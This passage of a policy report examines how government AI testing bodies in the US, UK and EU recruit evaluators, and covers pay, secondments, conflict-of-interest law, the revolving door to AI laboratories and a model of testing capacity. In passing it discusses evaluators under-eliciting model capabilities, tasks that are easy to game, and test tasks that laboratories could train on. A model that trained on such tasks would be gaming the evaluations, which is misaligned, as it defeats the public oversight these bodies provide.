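The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that relies on philanthropy, has placed people with AI and biosecurity expertise in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks since the early 2020s. Its yearly classes have ranged from roughly a dozen people to several dozen, and many alumni have stayed in policy work. TechCongress started with two fellows in 2016 and has since placed more than 100 technologists with members and committees of Congress, usually for about a year. One of its early fellows, the privacy researcher Chris Soghoian, joined Senator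 Ron Wyden's office and stayed on as an adviser.

TechCongress and the Horizon fellowship mainly produce people who can explain technology to officials. Congress does not test models, so TechCongress does not directly add to the supply of evaluators, though a staff member who understands confidence intervals may ask better questions about CAISI's budget. A Horizon fellow could join CAISI, but the programme recruits for policy careers, and an engineer who wants to spend two years building software around models would be an unusual applicant.

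A proposed NIST foundation could pay for fellowships designed around testing. The EPIC Act, introduced in the previous Congress and again in this one, would set up the foundation as a non-profit to raise money from companies, charities and others for work that NIST is badly placed to do itself. IFP recommends the bill and lists large fellowship programmes among the possible uses of the money, but warns that the bill may not pass. Similar foundations already support the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy.

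IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including $195,200 in salary. With $5 million a year, a foundation could fully fund 14 fellows, or 25 if it paid only their salaries and CAISSI covered the rest. Twenty-five fellows would nearly double the unit's current staff, but CAISSI would need about $3.9 million a year of its own for their non-salary costs. IFP therefore wants the foundation to add to congressional funding, not replace it. Donors could also withdraw after a year or two, and gifts from AI companies would raise the same concern about influence as the fees in the Great American AI Act draft.

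The foundation would not open the IPA to companies, so a laboratory engineer would still need to work for a non-profit employer for 90 days first. A foundation could, however, pay a university or METR to hire the engineer, who would then have a salary while the paperwork went through.

### Secondments in Britain and the EU

British departments may take people on secondment from companies, universities and public bodies. Secondees remain employed by their home organisation, and the department usually reimburses some or all of their salary. Civil service rules allow secondments of up to two years without open competition. Yarin Gal, the first research director of the government taskforce that became AISI, kept a post at the University of Oxford.

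AISI could therefore legally borrow an engineer directly from Google DeepMind. At the junior engineer's $390,000 package, a full refund would cost about £293,000 a year, twice AISI's top salary, for a person who might work beside a permanent colleague on £90,000. Such a loan is realistic only if the laboratory bears much of the cost, and it would then be paying someone to help test its own products or its rivals'. AISI does not seem to have published how many secondees it has or where they come from, so it is hard to tell how often it has accepted such an arrangement. Universities pay far less, so their staff are cheaper to borrow and the loans are easier to defend.

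British fellowships have also received outside funding. In 2025 the government announced a scheme to place engineers in government for a year. The Alan Turing Institute would run it with $1 million from Meta. The engineers were to build open-source tools for public services rather than evaluate models.

The EU relies on seconded national experts. A ministry, national agency or university lends an employee to the Commission and keeps paying their salary, while the Commission adds allowances for living in Brussels. Secondments last from six months to two years and can be extended to four, or in exceptional cases six. The rules are designed for public bodies and non-profit research organisations, so an engineer at DeepMind or the French laboratory Mistral is generally ineligible, as an Anthropic engineer is under the American act.

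The most useful sources of seconded staff for the AI Office are probably national cyber security agencies such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI. Their staff know how real intrusions work and may already hold a clearance, but they are less likely to have experience of drawing out the full capabilities of an unreleased frontier model. A seconded expert costs the AI Office little, which matters because its number of posts depends on the EU budget. The member state, however, loses a specialist it probably needs for its own duties under the AI Act.

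The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, up to 60 people on renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model. Members keep their other jobs but must be independent of AI developers. The panel gives the office part-time expertise from people it could not hire, but no one to run tests every day.

### A laboratory engineer's two years

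Suppose the junior engineer from the earlier example has been at a laboratory for a year, earning $195,000 in cash and $195,000 in shares, and goes to CAISSI on Tech Force terms. Suppose also that the agency pays $175,000, the middle of the programme's range, and that the share price stays flat. The comparison leaves out the federal pension because employees normally need five years' service to earn one.

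An engineer's total pay during unpaid leave depends largely on whether the laboratory pauses the vesting of their shares or lets it continue. The last column shows a staff loan that companies could make if Congress opened the IPA to them, with the agency reimbursing half of the cash salary.

| Over two years | Leave, vesting stops | Leave, vesting continues | Loan from the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
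| Agency pays | $350,000 | $350,000 | $195,000 |
| Laboratory pays | Nothing | $390,000 | $585,000 |
| Engineer receives | $350,000 | $740,000 | $780,000 |
| Engineer gives up | $430,000 | $40,000 | Nothing |

As the laboratory's contribution rises, the engineer's sacrifice falls from $430,000 to almost nothing, and under the loan the public cost falls too. These savings help explain why the Institute for Law & AI wants Congress to consider extending the IPA to companies. Congress has already allowed something similar at the Defense Department, which has an exchange programme with private firms under a 2016 law. But in the arrangement that costs taxpayers least, the laboratory supplies three-quarters of the evaluator's income. Even continued vesting gives the engineer a stake in the company, and ethics rules on unvested shares may not permit it.

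The engineer arrives with recent experience of getting strong results from the laboratory's models. That advantage fades, and after two years the engineer knows more about CAISI's methods than about current practice at the laboratory.

When a seconded engineer returns to their employer, the code, transcripts and written procedures stay with the agency. The engineer mostly takes away judgement about which test scores to distrust and which software breaks under a new kind of model, along with knowledge of how far other companies' models got and where they stalled. Some of this would help any laboratory prepare a model for the next government test. Confidentiality terms give the agency some protection, but the engineer will still remember which tasks were easy to game.

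A successor could pick up some of that judgement by working alongside the engineer for, say, three months, at an extra cost of about $44,000 in salary. Because hiring takes up to six months, the agency would have to start looking in month 15 of a 24-month posting. Most agencies will find it hard to recruit a replacement for someone who has only recently become fully useful.

### Matching the posting to the work

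Temporary staff are best suited to building tests. Building a simulated company network or a set of biology tasks takes a subject expert months of concentrated work and produces software that others can use. IPA postings fit this well because they can last up to four years, and universities, METR and the research centres that work for the Defense and Energy Departments all employ suitable people. The agency needs at least one permanent engineer to take over each test and keep it up to date.

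Short-term appointments are less suited to testing new models, because the work arrives at short notice, repeats with every release, and goes better when evaluators have practised on earlier models. A team with ten posts, all on two-year terms, would average eight people if each post stayed empty for six months between occupants. If each newcomer also needed three months to learn the tools, the team would have the equivalent of seven trained people. A permanent team of ten with the SEC's turnover of 4% to 8% would lose less than one person a year. Companies may also object to showing unreleased models to an evaluator who is due back at a competitor. A few fellows in a mostly permanent team would bring in recent laboratory experience while limiting these problems.

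The ordinary routes are too slow for a crisis. AISI reported on Mythos in six days. An American agency that started arranging an IPA posting the day Anthropic announced the model, in April 2026, could have expected the evaluator to arrive between July and October. An agency might bring someone in within days or a couple of weeks under Schedule A's critical-need clause, but only if that person already had a security clearance or didn't need one.

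The Institute for Law & AI therefore proposes a national AI reserve corps of outside specialists whom the government has appointed and cleared in advance. Reservists would keep their ordinary jobs. In an emergency, such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, an agency could call them up for days or weeks as special government employees, within the 130-day limit. They would receive federal rates of pay or a stipend, which their employers would be encouraged to top up, and their jobs would be protected like those of military reservists. The institute also wants the corps to hold exercises, perhaps twice a year and alongside AI conferences that many reservists would attend anyway. Former officials warned it that civilian experts who have never worked together get confused about who is in charge.

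Such a reserve would be cheap compared with permanent staff. If 100 reservists trained for ten days a year at about $750 a day, the top ordinary federal rate, their pay would total $750,000, roughly the cost of two full-time engineers by IFP's figures. The managing office and security clearances would cost extra.

The institute considers the White House, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and NIST as possible homes for the corps. Several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less likely to join a programme run by Homeland Security, because of its bureaucracy and some of its work. NIST understands the subject, but the institute doubts the testing unit could take on another large task with its present resources. OPM could create the corps through a new Schedule A clause, but the institute prefers an act of Congress, which could also provide money and higher pay.

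The plan's greatest weakness is that an AI emergency would make reservists most valuable to their employers just when the government called them up. A laboratory whose model had been stolen would want to keep its security engineers, and its competitors would be checking their own systems. Lenders under the IPA can withdraw their people at any time, and an employer who merely tolerates reserve service could discourage it in less open ways. The law would also bar many laboratory staff from working on an incident involving their own company. The reserve could probably rely more on staff of the federally funded research centres, because more of them already hold clearances and their employers exist to serve the government.

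## Conflicts of interest and the revolving door

An engineer who joins a testing body from a laboratory often still holds the laboratory's shares, and an evaluator who leaves may soon work for a company whose models they tested. Critics call this movement the revolving door. Legislators wrote most of the rules on it for industries such as defence and banking, where an agency deals with hundreds of companies. AI testing bodies deal with only a handful of laboratories, so a rule that keeps an official away from one company removes much of their work.

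### Shares, recusal and disclosure

Two American criminal statutes matter most to someone who joins the government while owning company shares. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive-branch employees from taking a substantial part in a government matter that will directly and predictably affect their own finances. The law treats the finances of a spouse or minor child as the employee's own, along with those of any organisation that employs the person or is negotiating to hire them. Section 209 prohibits employees from accepting outside pay for their government work and prohibits companies from paying it. Both statutes cover people on loan from universities and non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), although that act lets the home institution keep paying them.

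An employee with a conflict under section 208 can stay out of the matter (recusal), sell the shares (divestment) or ask the agency for a written waiver. Someone with no more than $15,000 of a listed company's shares may still work on a matter involving that company. The junior engineer in the earlier example would exceed that limit within one quarter, because about $49,000 of shares vest every three months at $83 a share.

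Selling the shares removes the conflict permanently. Government employees who must sell can get a certificate that postpones their capital gains tax if they move the proceeds into diversified funds or government bonds. But staff of an unlisted company such as OpenAI can generally sell only when the company arranges a sale, and newly listed companies such as Anthropic usually stop staff from selling for the first few months. Nobody can sell shares that have not vested.

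An engineer who owns no shares still has to stay out of most matters involving a former employer for a year. Ethics officials can lift this restriction if the government's need for the person outweighs the doubt about their impartiality. They rely on disclosure forms to check for conflicts. Senior officials file theirs publicly, but most evaluators would file confidential ones, so an outsider reading one of the American testing unit's assessments cannot tell whether the people who ran the tests own shares in the developer.

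Britain relies more on individual agreements. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an investor in AI companies when he began leading its predecessor, a government taskforce, in June 2023. According to the UK government, he agreed to sell his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI because they fell within the taskforce's scope. Anthropic's value has since multiplied, so the agreement probably cost him a lot of money. EU staff must declare their interests before being hired, and the Staff Regulations require them to hand over any matter in which they have a personal stake.

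### The opinion on unvested shares

Because of US Tech Force, the federal programme of two-year technical posts, the government had to decide how section 209 applies to unvested shares. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wanted managers from technology companies to join on unpaid leave while their shares kept vesting, which looks much like a company paying a federal employee. OPM asked the Justice Department, whose lawyers said in February 2026 that the arrangement could be lawful. They published their reasons on 3 March in the department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026).

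The argument depends on the statute's phrase "compensation for services". The department's lawyers have long held that an outside payment is illegal only if it has an "intentional, direct link" to the government work. They look for that link with six questions:

- Do the agency and the company have substantial dealings?
- Could the employee influence the government on the company's behalf?
- Does the company say that it is paying for government service?
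- Do the circumstances suggest some other motive?
- Would people who don't work for the government get the same benefit?
- Does the company hand out the benefit on a basis unrelated to government service?

The lawyers applied these questions to an invented case. In December 2024 a large listed company awards an employee shares that vest quarterly over three years, on the sole condition that they stay employed there. In January 2026 the employee takes a year of unpaid leave to work for an agency. The lawyers reasoned that the employee had earned the shares before government service was in prospect. The company makes no new decision about the shares, which would vest in the same way during parental leave. The lawyers compared this case with one in which a company counts a year in government towards an employee's seniority.

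The conclusion depends on several conditions. A company should make any discretionary share awards before it decides whom to nominate, and a new award during the posting could create the illegal link. Employees on government leave must not receive better benefits than colleagues on other kinds of leave. The lawyers also assumed that the employee would work at grade 14 on separate technology projects, would not make policy, and would stay out of "any matter affecting their origin company". They did not consider shares in start-ups, whose policies vary more, so it is unclear how far their reasoning protects someone on leave from OpenAI.

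These assumptions fit an evaluator poorly. The lawyers saw a possible problem when a small agency has large dealings with the company, and CAISI had perhaps 30 to 40 staff and depended on voluntary agreements with the laboratories. An evaluator can also influence the government on a company's behalf by writing a mild report, which may be all the company wants. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on recusal.

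The scope of the recusal matters because an evaluator could profit from a rival's bad test result. If an engineer on leave from Anthropic reports that an OpenAI model is dangerous and OpenAI delays the release, Anthropic may gain customers. A 10% rise in Anthropic's share price would add about $39,000 to the shares vesting during the two-year posting in the earlier example, more than a fifth of the engineer's $175,000 federal salary. Recusal from "any matter affecting their origin company" would leave the engineer almost no frontier testing to do if it covered rivals' models, but a narrower rule would let the engineer test every competitor and then return to Anthropic.

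Ethics lawyers had already objected to the arrangement for ordinary technology projects. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) quotes Richard Painter, who was an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, as saying that advising the government on AI while holding AI shares "would have been a no-go" there. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, asked who such a person would be more loyal to. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government was replacing technologists it had pushed out with people who might still be beholden to a company. OPM expected the opinion to matter mainly for the 100 or more managers it was recruiting from partner companies.

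Scott Kupor, OPM's director, accepts that there is some risk of conflicts of interest, but he told Fortune that the government tends to ignore the benefits of an appointment as soon as it sees any danger of conflict (Rogelberg, *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, 2026). He also said that OPM would not put recruits from industry in a position to make purchasing decisions. That safeguard does little for a testing body, where evaluators' influence comes from what they report.

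Kupor points out in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026) that the opinion binds the whole executive branch and that its fourth footnote extends the reasoning to people outside Tech Force. The American testing unit could therefore try to use it for its own recruits. In the earlier two-year comparison, continued vesting cut an engineer's sacrifice from $430,000 to $40,000, so the opinion is worth far more to a recruit than any pay rise Congress is considering. But the recruits it helps most also have the most reason to care about their old employer's share price.

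### The removal of Collin Burns

Burns's case concerned a past job, and there is no public evidence that shares played a part. The Commerce Department chose him in April 2026 to lead CAISI. He had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

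There are two accounts of what happened next. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. In the Commerce Department's account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

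The accounts conflict less than they seem to. A new director can spend four days at work before the paperwork is finished, and the department never said why it changed its mind. The Post's explanation is the only one available, and the dispute with Anthropic makes it plausible. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the commerce secretary to justify the removal and wrote that many people attributed it to hostility towards Burns's former employer (Khanna, 2026).

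Ordinary conflict rules could have dealt with Burns's past. He could have sold any shares and left decisions about Anthropic to a deputy for a year, which would have been awkward for the unit just after Anthropic announced Mythos, but manageable. Candidates can check such rules before they apply, but not whether the White House will object to their last employer. An Anthropic engineer who joins the unit now risks giving up unvested shares for a job that lasts a few days, even if the recusal rules would allow the appointment.

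### Disputes over donors

Private funding of government fellows raises a different question, because the donor may have no dealings with the agency. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies with money from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's leaders was married to Anthropic's president. Critics argued that the network steered Washington towards distant catastrophic risks and towards licensing rules that would protect the largest laboratories from competition.

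The US AI Safety Institute faced the same complaint. In December 2023, senior members of the House science committee from both parties questioned NIST's plans to fund outside research for the institute without an open competition. Politico reported that the expected recipients included RAND, a research organisation that had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. The following spring, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that Open Philanthropy also supported. The Commerce Department later appointed him.

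The critics have shown how donors could influence agencies, but not that any decision changed as a result. A host office picks its fellow, sets the work and can end the posting, and a donor cannot punish a fellow for a report it dislikes. But the donor does control who applies, since it funds people who already share its worries about risk. Conflict-of-interest law does not cover shared beliefs, and could not without excluding most people who choose this work. Naming each fellow's funder would at least let readers judge for themselves. Drawing on several donors with different views would also weaken the complaint, though an agency short of money can seldom be selective.

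### Who has left, and for where

None of the three bodies publishes its staff turnover, so the evidence consists of individual moves. The clearest is that of Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the US AI Safety Institute. When she left in February 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under her the institute had agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Nothing suggests that she favoured the company, and the agreements covered its main rival as well, but a leading figure on the government's side of those negotiations now works for one of the companies on the other side.

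British records are better, but they miss most evaluators. Records from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent until July 2026, cover only the two lowest grades of the senior civil service and advisers of equal rank. They list ten departures between January 2025 and March 2026, two of them to Anthropic and none to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Neither person who joined Anthropic had a job title that suggests they worked at AISI. AISI's highest technical base salary, £76,475, probably corresponds to the grade just below the senior civil service, so an evaluator who moved to a laboratory would not normally appear in these records.

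DSIT's conditions for departing staff vary, even between two who joined Anthropic. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, left on 28 February 2025 and started at Anthropic on 18 March. DSIT told McGregor to have no dealings with the government for three months and not to lobby for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year. James Lowe, DSIT's head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. DSIT told Lowe not to use privileged information but imposed no waiting period or lobbying ban. A colleague who joined the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, the following spring got a one-year lobbying ban, as did a communications director who moved to English cricket, according to DSIT (2026).

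The lighter treatment of engineers may reflect that they have no reason to lobby. But a testing body has more reason to worry about what a departing engineer knows, such as how a rival's unreleased model performed or which tasks are easy to game. A lobbying ban doesn't protect that knowledge, and the promise not to use privileged information protects it only if the former employer can tell when someone breaks the promise.

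Some of the best-known moves involve politicians and advisers. Rishi Sunak, who announced AISI as prime minister, and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, both took roles at Anthropic. Each received a two-year lobbying ban, according to City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll*. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, who had joined AISI's advisory board in November 2023, took a job at Anthropic that involved dealing with governments. He planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and a government department had cleared the arrangement.

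Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called Clifford's roles at ARIA and Anthropic "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked ministers whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Anthropic had denied that the roles conflicted. Clifford resigned from ARIA three days after the letter but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, according to Figueiredo's *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (2026).

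People also leave for places other than laboratories. Geoffrey Irving left AISI to start a non-profit, and at least two of the AI Office's staff went to AISI. If AISI's technical staff left at the rate typical of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after its pay reform, 4% to 8% a year, four to eight people would leave each year. Even if all of them joined laboratories, the public would probably learn of it only from their online profiles.

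### Cooling-off rules

| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a leaver ask first? | Yes, for one year (grade 6 and below) or two years (senior staff) | No | Yes, for two years |
| Can the government block or delay the job? | It can advise a wait of up to two years | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes, if the job relates to the last three years' work and conflicts with the institution's interests |
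| Limits on contact | Set case by case; two years for the most senior officials | Permanent on specific matters the person worked on; one year with the old agency for highly paid staff | Usually one year for senior officials |
| Who decides | Mostly the leaver's own department | The statute | The institution |

The American rules limit what former officials may do for a new employer much more than where they may work. An evaluator at the American testing unit can join a laboratory the day after leaving and help it prepare for the next government test. But the evaluator may never try to influence the government on the laboratory's behalf about a specific matter they personally handled, which would probably include a testing agreement with that company.

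Highly paid staff may not lobby their old agency about anything for a year after leaving. The law sets the salary threshold for this rule at 86.5% of a senior official's pay rate, and the Office of Government Ethics announces the figure. In 2025 it was about $195,230, just above the ordinary pay cap of $195,200. A specialist whom NIST hired at $289,000 under its special authority would be above the threshold, so Congress's proposals for more such posts would also put more evaluators under the one-year ban.

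The UK government's *Business appointment rules* are meant to prevent suspicion that a job is a "reward for past favours" and to stop companies from buying inside knowledge of competitors or future policy. They are part of civil servants' terms of employment and are not set in statute. The government moved oversight of the most senior cases to the Civil Service Commission in October 2025. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible, complained that the old system was too slow and "puts people off government roles", according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*.

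In April 2026 the Civil Service Commission began its first audits of how departments apply revolving-door rules to lower-grade staff (Markson, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*, 2026). The audits could show how often AISI's evaluators leave for AI laboratories, if the commission chooses to examine this. After Clifford's move to Anthropic, openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* called for a legally required cooling-off period.

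The EU has the strongest formal power, since the Commission can forbid former staff from taking a job, but it has seldom done so. In 2022 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, urged it to block high-risk moves temporarily when imposing conditions would not be enough. No public list records where former AI Office staff have gone.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

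Economists have two theories about how the prospect of a private job changes an official's behaviour. An official might go easy on companies in the hope of being hired by them. Or the official might work harder, to show potential employers they can handle difficult cases. To tell the two apart, researchers need a record of each official's individual decisions and next job, and a comparison that the job could not have affected.

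*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners favoured law firms that later hired them to work on clients' patent applications. The study compared how an examiner treated the future employer with how the same examiner treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated that employer. Examiners approved roughly 13% to 18% more applications from firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The extra patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

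*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC cases tended to be tougher when their lawyers later joined private law firms. The study traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Its measures of toughness included the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. However, the study found some signs of softer enforcement among lawyers based in Washington.

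Bank examiners' individual decisions are mostly secret, so the evidence on bank regulators comes from job changes. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses a large sample of online CVs. It finds that more regulators moved to private jobs in periods of intense enforcement, the opposite of what one would expect if banks were rewarding leniency. It suggests that regulators learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge, which could give them a reason to favor complicated rules. Departures also rose in booms, and better-educated staff left sooner. The study cannot show whether a particular examiner went easy on a particular bank.

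Credit analysts rate how likely companies are to repay their debts, and some leave to work for a company they rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts rated their future employers more generously than the other agencies did, but they did not inflate the ratings of other companies. *The Job Rating Game* (Elisabeth Kempf, 2020) found that analysts whom investment banks later hired were more accurate than their colleagues, except when they rated securities that their future employers had arranged.

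These results differ largely because future employers want different things. A patent firm gains when an examiner approves its client's application, and a rated company pays less interest when an analyst rates it generously. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gains nothing when the agency goes easy on another firm's client, but it profits when the SEC is tough and the firm's own staff know how to fight it.

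### Which of these AI testing resembles

Evaluators at AISI and its American counterpart most closely resemble credit analysts, because the laboratories they test are also their likely future employers. Rating agencies and voluntary testing bodies cannot fine anyone. Both rely on companies for information that outsiders lack, and both have influence because other people act on their opinions. But a rating affects what a company pays to borrow, while a good test result brings a laboratory little beyond reputation and a smoother release. A laboratory therefore has less to gain from a friendly evaluator than a borrower has from a friendly analyst. That would change if governments attached legal consequences to test results.

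Laboratories also have a reason to reward tough testing, since they can fix the flaws that testers find before release. A red-teamer who breaks a model's safeguards in a few hours, as AISI's team did, has shown a skill that a laboratory's own safety team needs. Career ambition therefore gives evaluators a reason to find flaws, which mostly serves the public interest.

An evaluator's interests can diverge from the public's when the evaluator draws out a model's abilities and describes the result. Suppose a well-built test setup would let a model complete an attack in 30% of attempts, but an evaluator stops improving the setup when the rate is 10%. The chance of seeing no success in ten attempts rises from about 3% to 35%. The transcripts would look like those of an honest test that ran out of time. That similarity would make leniency harder to detect than in patent examination, where researchers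 can count the bad applications an examiner approves.

The small number of laboratories also makes favouritism harder to detect. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how an examiner treated one firm with how the same examiner treated hundreds of others. But almost every company that AISI tests could plausibly hire AISI's staff. An evaluator who wanted to remain employable at all of them might be slightly lenient with each, and comparing laboratories would not reveal the bias.

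The AI Office differs because it can compel access and impose fines. Its staff are more like bank examiners, and a lenient decision could save a company a lot of money. Its citizenship rules and slow hiring mean fewer of its staff come from AI laboratories. That reduces conflicts of interest from past jobs, but not from jobs they might want next.

None of these studies involved AI, and AI evaluators may face a larger pay gap than any of the groups studied, which could strengthen either motive. Both the patent and credit-rating studies found leniency towards specific future employers, so the evidence supports guarding against it. The evidence gives no reason to assume that evaluators who plan to leave do worse work in general.

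### What the remedies cost

Recusal reduces capacity more in a small agency than in a large one. If only four people at an agency can run a complete cyber test and two of them came from the same laboratory, recusing those two halves the agency's capacity to run the test whenever that laboratory releases a model. The agency can reduce the loss by letting recused staff build tests and tools for general use while others run them and write the report. Recusal should start when an evaluator begins talking to a laboratory about a job, as section 208 already requires. The studies found bias towards future employers but did not measure the effect of past employment.

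Rotating evaluators among laboratories limits the time each person spends with one company. American rules similarly require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. But models from different laboratories respond to different techniques, and a new evaluator has to learn them during a test period of days or weeks. In a small team, rotation would therefore make evaluators more independent but less able to elicit what the models can do.

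Having a second evaluator repeat part of the test would address the problem more directly. Repeating a tenth of the tasks with a separate setup adds roughly a tenth to the testing time, and a large difference in scores exposes an unfinished setup. The check works better when the evaluators work for different agencies. AISI and CAISI assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026, and doing the same for American models would prevent any single evaluator's ambitions from determining a result.

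Agencies can publish their test methods without losing recruits, and may attract some, but they have to withhold the test tasks themselves, since a laboratory could train its next model on them. Published methods let outsiders ask why a team made only ten attempts or gave the model no place to keep notes. The administration's June 2026 ban on publishing assessments therefore also removed a safeguard against lenient testing.

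Longer cooling-off periods cost evaluators the most. The junior engineer already gives up about $490,000 by taking a two-year American posting. If the law then barred the engineer from every laboratory for a year, and the engineer worked at a non-profit for $195,000 instead of at a laboratory for $390,000, the loss would grow by another $195,000, or about 40%. Marc Law and Cheryl Long's *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011) compared American states with and without limits on later jobs for utility regulators. Commissioners in states with limits had less expertise and served shorter terms. States that adopted limits may have differed in other ways, so the limits were not necessarily the cause.

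The government would lose fewer people under a narrower ban. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined in the past year but lets them join any other. An equivalent rule for AI would bar evaluators only from laboratories whose models they had recently tested, though for a team that tests every major release, that could still be most laboratories.

Governments could also pay departing staff to wait before joining an AI lab. If eight of AISI's technical staff left each year on £90,000 salaries and the institute kept paying them for six months, the cost would be about £360,000 before pensions, or roughly half of one per cent of its £66 million budget. Over the same six months, an American junior engineer would receive about $60,000 from the agency instead of $195,000 from the lab, which would increase the income given up for a two-year posting by about a quarter.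 Most of the rivals' unreleased models that the engineer knew about would be on sale by the end of the wait, so much of that knowledge would have lost its value.

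## Whether staff or computing limits public testing

Recusal, waiting periods and repeat tests use up evaluators' time. How much this reduces an agency's testing depends on whether a shortage of evaluators is what limits it. A test also needs computing power, a model that the developer agrees to provide, and enough days to do the work. If one of these is the limit, the agency could lose some staff time without testing any less.

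### A simple model of testing

The scarce input, or binding constraint, is the one where an extra dollar would buy the most extra testing, even if it is a small part of an agency's budget. The budget does not show which input that is. Salaries may take 80% of the money because engineers are expensive, while those same engineers wait for computers.

If every test needs fixed amounts of staff time, computing, access and days, then:

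**tests completed = the smallest of S ÷ s, C ÷ c, A ÷ a and T ÷ t**

The capital letters stand for the agency's yearly supply of evaluator-days (S), money for computing (C), models that developers provide (A) and days of access before release (T). The lowercase letters stand for the amount of each that one full test needs. The numbers below are invented.

| Input | Available in a year | Needed for one full test | Tests it allows |
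|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,640 evaluator-days (12 people) | 120 evaluator-days | 22 |
| Computing | $2 million | $80,000 | 25 |
| Model access | 15 models | 1 model | 15 |
| Time before release | 150 days (10 per model) | 15 days | 10 |

This agency can do the equivalent of ten full tests. In practice it would test all 15 models but finish only about two-thirds of each test. Its 12 evaluators are its largest expense, at about $4.2 million a year on IFP's estimate of $350,000 per post, but neither another evaluator nor more computing would let it do more testing, because the limit is the time developers allow for each model. If developers allowed 30 days per model, the number of models would become the limit, and if they also offered 30 models, staff would become the limit.

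Real testing is more flexible than the formula. A larger team can finish sooner by dividing up the reading, and a good engineer can reduce the computing a test needs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face article, describes a $22,000 experiment in which the most expensive agent set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. An agency without good engineers can therefore appear short of computing.

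### Why more money may not produce more engineers

Suppose that developers now give the agency enough models for long enough, so that its 12 evaluators limit it to 22 tests although it has enough computing for 25. If the agency could pay any salary, it would raise its offer until a thirteenth evaluator accepted. Under a pay cap, the post stays empty if nobody suitable will work for the capped salary, however much money the agency has. The agency then still runs only 22 tests, and any computing budget above $1.76 million goes unused.

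Cloud companies sell ordinary computing at a market price, so an agency can get twice as much by spending roughly twice as much. A legislature can therefore fix a computing shortage in one budget, but a shortage of engineers can continue however much the budget grows if a pay cap limits the salaries the agency can offer.

An extra dollar buys the capped agency no more testing, whether it goes to salaries or to computing. Unspent money therefore doesn't show that the agency has enough of everything. A finance ministry would learn more by asking what the agency would pay for one more evaluator if the law allowed it.

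AISI's allowance and NIST's 15 special posts ease the limits on government pay. The shortage that money cannot fix is mainly of people who can draw out a new model's full abilities, so an agency can fill every planned post and still have too few of them.

### What the $84 million plan assumes

The most detailed public costing of a testing body is the one that IFP published in May 2026 for CAISI. It has two versions, at $26 million and $84 million a year. IFP adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then sets contracting at 10% of the resulting sum and computing at 8%. If P is the cost of staff, the total budget is P × 1.1 × 1.18, or about 1.3P, which implies this breakdown:

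| | $84 million plan | $26 million plan |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $64.7 million | $20.0 million |
| Other overheads | $6.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Contracting | $7.1 million | $2.2 million |
| Computing | $5.7 million | $1.8 million |
| Posts at $350,000 | about 185 | about 57 |

IFP's list of tasks suggests slightly fewer than 185 posts for the larger plan. Its four groups of tasks cost $52 million, enough for 149 posts. Adding one support post for every six or ten technical staff, the ratios IFP uses, would bring the total to between 164 and 174 posts and the budget to between $74 million and $79 million. IFP gives its total as "up to $84M", so 185 posts is probably the top of the range.

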